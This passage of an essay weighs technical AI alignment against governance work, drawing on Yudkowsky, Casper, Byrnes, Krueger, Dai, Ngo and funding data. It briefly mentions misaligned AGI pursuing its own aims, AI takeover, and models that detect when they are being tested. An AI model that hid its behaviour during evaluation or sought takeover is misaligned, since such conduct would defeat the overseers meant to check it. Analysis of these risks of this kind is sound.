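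Yudkowsky's answer in 2022 was a technological fix on a global scale. Whoever built the first aligned AGI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, which he called a "pivotal act". His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He did not recommend this, but used it to show how powerful the system would have to be. On this plan the political problem becomes part of the technical one, because the aligned AI must also be able to do the politicians' job by force. As Yudkowsky said, that makes the technical problem much harder. It would also leave billions of people living with the results of an act they had not been consulted about.

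His pessimism did not keep MIRI working mainly on alignment. In January 2024 the institute announced that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that MIRI's priority was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Astro Teller's advice to do the hardest part first assumes that a team that fails can drop the project. If MIRI's researchers had dropped theirs, the AI companies would have carried on developing AI. So people who think alignment is extremely hard may have the strongest reason to work on politics, because they need more time.

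### When politics looks harder

Holly Elmore organises protests for a pause in AI development, and Rob Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023), Elmore said that people she knew in the field seemed to find politics harder than technical work, and Miles said he did too. He thought people can break down a technical problem, but politics is so chaotic that actions often have the opposite of their intended effect, and experts get few chances to find out whether they are right. He saw at least a 20% chance that any policy he loudly advocated would make things worse.

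A 20% chance of doing harm is a weaker objection than it sounds, because if the possible harm and benefit are equally large, the expected benefit is still four times the expected harm. Miles accepted that uncertainty shouldn't stop him from trying, but he couldn't feel the fervour that campaigning seems to need.

He compared the choice to a group project at school, where a capable pupil can either get everybody to cooperate or do all the work alone, and working alone often looks much easier. He then seemed to doubt the comparison, suggesting that perhaps everyone had learned the wrong lesson at school because the technical part of a group project is "artificially easy". Teachers set projects that pupils can finish, but nobody designed the alignment problem to be solvable. Elmore trained as an evolutionary biologist, and her instinct was that technical problems outside the classroom are very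 hard. In biology, she said, the same procedure can fail sixty times and then suddenly work.

Miles also thought that reliable birth control had probably done more for women than campaigners had, and that cheap clean energy would account for most of the progress on climate change. Weinberg used nearly the same examples. Elmore broadly shared this view of history but thought it irrelevant. She wanted to know whether campaigners could now give researchers enough time to finish, and that can't be determined from technology's general tendency to matter more than protest.

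In a comment below the conversation, Miles wrote that he tended to see a properly aligned AGI as "a straightforward win condition", though he had not considered the view very deeply. This is about as close as anyone in the discussion came to the "once solved" argument. Another commenter thought there were simple tricks for aligning AI but none for making governments competent. If that is true, researchers will probably find the tricks anyway, and the greater difficulty of politics is a reason to put any spare effort there, unless governments can't be improved.

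### Casper, Byrnes and the nuclear example

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), the AI researcher Stephen Casper defines alignment as getting an AI system to serve its operator's goals. He argues that alignment is enough for safety only if operators are reliably benevolent and responsible, and if the combined effects of many systems don't cause a disaster. He doubts both conditions will hold. Powerful technologies have consistently spread, so he expects that some of the leading developers will eventually be malicious or reckless.

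Casper's main example is nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users want, whether that is producing energy or destroying cities. Engineers have more or less solved the technical problem, but the world is still in danger of nuclear war because of its institutions. Casper also thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely to come from people who were following the best safety practices of their day.

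The nuclear example shows that a technology can do what its users want without being safe. It is less useful for judging whether AI will do what its users want, since a warhead has no aims of its own. Ordinary technology gets people more of what they want, as Miles pointed out to Elmore, whereas a misaligned AGI would get more of what *it* wants. Technical difficulty has also helped nuclear governance. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and one reason so few countries have them is that bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make in secret. A finished AI model is easier to spread, because a thief can copy it onto a hard drive.

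The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes commented under Casper's essay that hardly anybody holds the view Casper was attacking. He could think of only one possible example, Dario Amodei, whose essay about a country of geniuses at least acknowledges other obstacles. He said that practically every alignment researcher he knew talked about governance all the time and that MIRI had moved into governance. He guessed that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, steered people into governance and technical work about equally.

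Casper answered that he cared about what people did rather than what they said, and that most of the people who study how to supervise AI, how it works inside and whether it deceives *acted* as if alignment were enough. Byrnes called this circular, because Casper had picked out the people who do alignment research and then complained that they do alignment research. Byrnes was right, since people can specialize in alignment without thinking it is enough. Casper has a better case against the AI companies, which choose how to spend billions of dollars. He thinks it suits them to present the danger as a technical problem, since the solution then involves building and selling more AI.

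Byrnes thinks alignment is necessary but not sufficient. He thinks people can avoid extinction only by never building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), or by working out how to build it safely and making sure that everyone who builds it does so. He compared this to research on dangerous viruses. By his account, the Wuhan Institute of Virology still studies viruses that could cause a pandemic with inadequate precautions, although much safer laboratories exist. Nobody would conclude from this that inventing the safer laboratories was a waste of time. He wants some people to make those laboratories cheaper and easier to use, others to campaign for their use, and others to campaign against doing the riskiest research at all.

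### What the disagreement depends on

Byrnes's position can be written as a formula. Let *n* be the chance that people never build superintelligence, *a* the chance that they find safe methods in time if they do build it, and *u* the chance that every builder then uses those methods. The chance of avoiding disaster is

*P* = *n* + (1 − *n*) × *a* × *u*.

The table gives three invented cases, all with *n* at 10%. The last three columns show how many percentage points *P* gains if one of the chances rises by ten points.

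| Case | *a* | *u* | *P* | Raising *n* | Raising *a* | Raising *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good methods, careless builders | 80% | 30% | 31.6% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Poor methods, careful builders | 20% | 80% | 24.4% | 8.4 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Poor methods, careless builders | 10% | 10% | 10.9% | 9.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Casper is close to the top row. When Byrnes pressed him, he said it was more likely than not that people were already good enough at alignment. If so, another alignment researcher adds little, and he is right to want better institutions. In the middle row, an alignment researcher is worth four times as much as somebody who gets builders to follow the rules. Byrnes thinks good methods and careful builders are both very hard to achieve, which puts him near the bottom row, where neither kind of progress helps much without the other. The bottom row also shows why MIRI changed course,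 since only preventing or postponing superintelligence makes much difference there. The table doesn't show how much work each ten-point change would take, and permanently preventing superintelligence would probably take far more work than the other two.

Byrnes told Casper that he should have written two posts, one announcing that alignment is easy and another warning that governance is in trouble. This was fair, because Casper's argument depends heavily on the claim that alignment is nearly good enough, and many readers who would accept the rest don't believe that claim.

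Some researchers have become more optimistic about alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But the Transformer article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

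Casper also answered the laboratory comparison. He agreed that safe laboratories are good, but said that progress on alignment also makes AI arrive sooner and makes misuse more dangerous, because a system that does what its operator wants is more useful to a criminal. If so, raising *a* in the formula lowers *n*. In the top row, better methods would do no good if they made people so eager to build that *n* fell by about four points. In the middle row, *n* would have to fall almost to zero to cancel the benefit. Casper's warning therefore matters most if he is right that builders are careless.

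### Can a smarter world coordinate?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Casper's essay made little sense for a different reason. He wrote that once people can control or align AI systems vastly more competent than themselves, today's problems of coordination and weak institutions will no longer be the ones that matter. He described most coordination problems as "things you can solve by being smarter". On this view, society faces a critical period of at most a few decades rather than an endless struggle. Habryka did not claim that the handover to such systems would be purely technical, or that he expected it to go well.

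Casper suspected that this view depended on some small group using AI to take over the world. He thought that unlikely, and worried that people could use the idea to justify harmful acts. Habryka denied assuming this. He said that the internet and the spread of democracy changed how nearly every government works, and that much smarter systems will force similar changes. He cared about whether institutions make good decisions and did not mind whether the present ones survive.

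Intelligence does solve some coordination problems. Suppose a country could gain $10 billion by secretly breaking an agreement on AI, and would lose $40 billion if the others caught it. If they have a 20% chance of catching it, the expected penalty is

0.2 × $40 billion = $8 billion,

so it cheats. If AI inspectors raise the chance to 50%, the expected penalty is $20 billion and the country keeps its word. But the cheat has AI too, and may use it to hide better. Greater intelligence on both sides could push the chance of detection either way. It also won't help where the parties understand one another perfectly and want incompatible things.

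A thought experiment by David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, suggests instead that perfect alignment could leave serious problems unsolved. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) asked what would happen if everybody woke up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. He didn't know, but he expected many people to start exploiting loopholes in laws and customs that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. If the change came smoothly, people might adapt their rules. He then asked what would happen if only OpenAI's Sam Altman woke up a million times smarter. A perfectly aligned AI that obeys each of its users resembles the first case and could bring something like anarchy. If it obeys its developer instead, it resembles the second case and gives one company extreme power.

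Habryka's argument also has a timing problem. A superintelligent mediator can't help with decisions people make before it exists, such as whether a company waits for safe methods or tries to beat its rivals. If a careless company builds a misaligned system first, nobody gets the mediator. Habryka may well be right about the world after a successful handover, but people would still need today's institutions to get there.

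*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, by Michael Dickens (2025), lists what might still go wrong after alignment, including deliberate misuse, permanent mass unemployment, the mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, a gradual loss of human influence, and moral error. Dickens thinks people would have to deal with all of these problems, and that research alone won't solve them within ten years. A commenter objected that if people can solve them, AI systems as capable as people can too. Dickens expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, because trainers can't easily judge philosophical answers. He therefore prefers a pause in AI development, though he doubts whether anyone can achieve one.

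Dickens also points out that solving a moral problem is different from acting on the solution. He says moral philosophers nearly agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. An AI could presumably explain the argument better than any philosopher, but people who like cheap meat would still have the same reason to ignore it.

### How a solved problem can hasten deployment

Krueger argues that improving alignment can make AI more dangerous before it makes it safer. A badly aligned system is not much use, so nobody is tempted to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful long before anyone can trust it, and companies rush to put it on the market. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger". A modest advance in alignment could take a technology into the ditch, and only a much larger one would take it out.

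Companies build risky AI systems because they keep the profit and share the risk with everyone. Krueger imagined a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that gamble would kill 8,000 people on average. He said that if such systems existed, people would probably all die very quickly. At those odds it would take about 700,000 separate gambles to reach an even chance of extinction, so his conclusion requires either a much higher risk or a great many gamblers. But the incentive he describes is real, and it also keeps coal power stations running when most of the damage falls on other countries.

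Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) makes a related argument about which problems researchers should choose. A problem is "legible" if company leaders and politicians can understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI while a legible problem is obviously unsolved, but they may well deploy one with a problem they don't understand. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

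Suppose researchers will solve a legible problem in eight years and an illegible one in ten. Leaders deploy the AI in year eight, two years before the illegible problem is solved. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in five years, leaders deploy in year five and the gap grows to five years. But if somebody explains the illegible problem well enough, leaders wait until year ten. This is why Dai thinks making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

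*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's list of examples, includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the danger that AI systems will be too bad at philosophy to avoid catastrophic mistakes. These problems are hard to explain to a busy minister, and Dai admits feeling somewhat hopeless about making the whole list understood.

The argument assumes that leaders will delay deploying AI while it has obvious problems. One commenter doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy AI despite obvious problems, solving those problems doesn't make deployment happen sooner and is simply an improvement. According to Dai, Paul Christiano, who helped develop a widely used method of training AI on human feedback, has made a different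 objection, that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem before they can tackle a less legible one.

Dai's worry is therefore strongest where leaders respond to evidence. Governance is also most likely to work there, so anyone convinced by the argument should be fairly hopeful about talking to governments.

### Political work can backfire

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, agrees that AI safety now needs much more political thinking, but his examples are mostly warnings. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), he argued that the movement had become big enough to do serious harm. A failed start-up goes bankrupt, but people who shape laws badly can leave a whole country worse off. He blamed environmentalists for making climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. He thought AI rules could similarly hinder safety techniques, or concentrate power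 so much that an AI could take over more easily.

Ngo thinks two reasonable fears lead people to favor opposite policies. People who fear that anyone with a chatbot will be able to make a biological weapon want central control of AI, while people who fear that a few officials or companies will use AI to control everybody want it to be widely available. He would like institutions with strong checks and balances, like a constitution, and wants people to work out how governments could use AI to build them. He acknowledges that he has no detailed plan.

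His talk also contains a small example of how hard political evidence is to read. He blamed regulation for Europe's slow growth, and showed that the American economy had grown by 55% since 2000 while the European Union's grew by 35%. A commenter pointed out that the American population had grown by about 20% and the European one by about 5%. Growth per person was

1.55 ÷ 1.20 = 1.29 in America and 1.35 ÷ 1.05 = 1.29 in Europe,

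so there was no difference left for regulation to explain. This supports Miles's complaint that people in politics seldom learn whether they were right. But alignment researchers have a similar difficulty if, as Yudkowsky believes, they can test their methods safely only on systems too weak to be dangerous.

### Where the people and the money are

Technical AI safety used to have far more people than the rest of the field. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, and 100 on everything else, including governance, policy and campaigning. By September 2025 the figures were about 600 and 500. The non-technical share rose from 25% to 45% in three years, which fits Byrnes's account of the field better than Casper's. McAleese lists MIRI in both categories, with ten people in technical research until 2024 and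 five in advocacy from then on.

The estimates are rough. They cover only people at organisations McAleese could identify, so they miss many university researchers who work on safety without using the name. They also include some people who do other things. One Cambridge institute was listed with 25 non-technical staff, but an employee there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

Funding is harder to divide between alignment research and governance. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training and recruiting people. Coefficient Giving expected to pass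 $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. These totals don't measure alignment research alone, because some of the people it trains go into governance. It gives no matching total for policy work.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, though this total counts some money twice. The recorded total for 2025 was nearly $570 million. Some of the 2026 money is clearly for governance. The Astralis Foundation, which aimed to reach about $100 million in 2026, supports international cooperation in Asia and European institutions' ability to govern AI. Jaan Tallinn, the original donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI.

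With budgets growing this fast, another capable person is probably worth more than another donation of ordinary size. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving is advertising for people to found new safety organisations, and offers the largest of them $20 million to more than $200 million. A person's choice between alignment research and governance should therefore depend a good deal on what they are good at. One commenter on the exchange between Casper and Byrnes did technical work because they were good at it, but agreed with Casper about the overall problem and gave almost all of their donations to governance.

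Krueger has gone further. In 2023 he was still asking for more technical work that would support governance, and compared AI with climate change, where forty years of scientific consensus had achieved far too little. He now runs Evitable, an organisation that aims to stop the race to superintelligence. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that he calls many alignment methods "silly" and wants enforceable international limits on what AI can do. He suggests that the most robust method would be to stop making advanced AI chips. Only a few factories can make the best chips, so controlling them would limit AI much as the scarcity of uranium and plutonium limits nuclear weapons. The article raises concerns about what governments would have to do to enforce such a ban.

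Governments might agree to limit AI development rather than ban it, and better alignment research would help them. They can't set a sensible limit on risk until someone can measure it, and outside testers need methods that work even on a model that can detect when it is being tested. Researchers can improve those methods without waiting for a treaty, but only a law can make an unwilling company allow tests of its strongest models.
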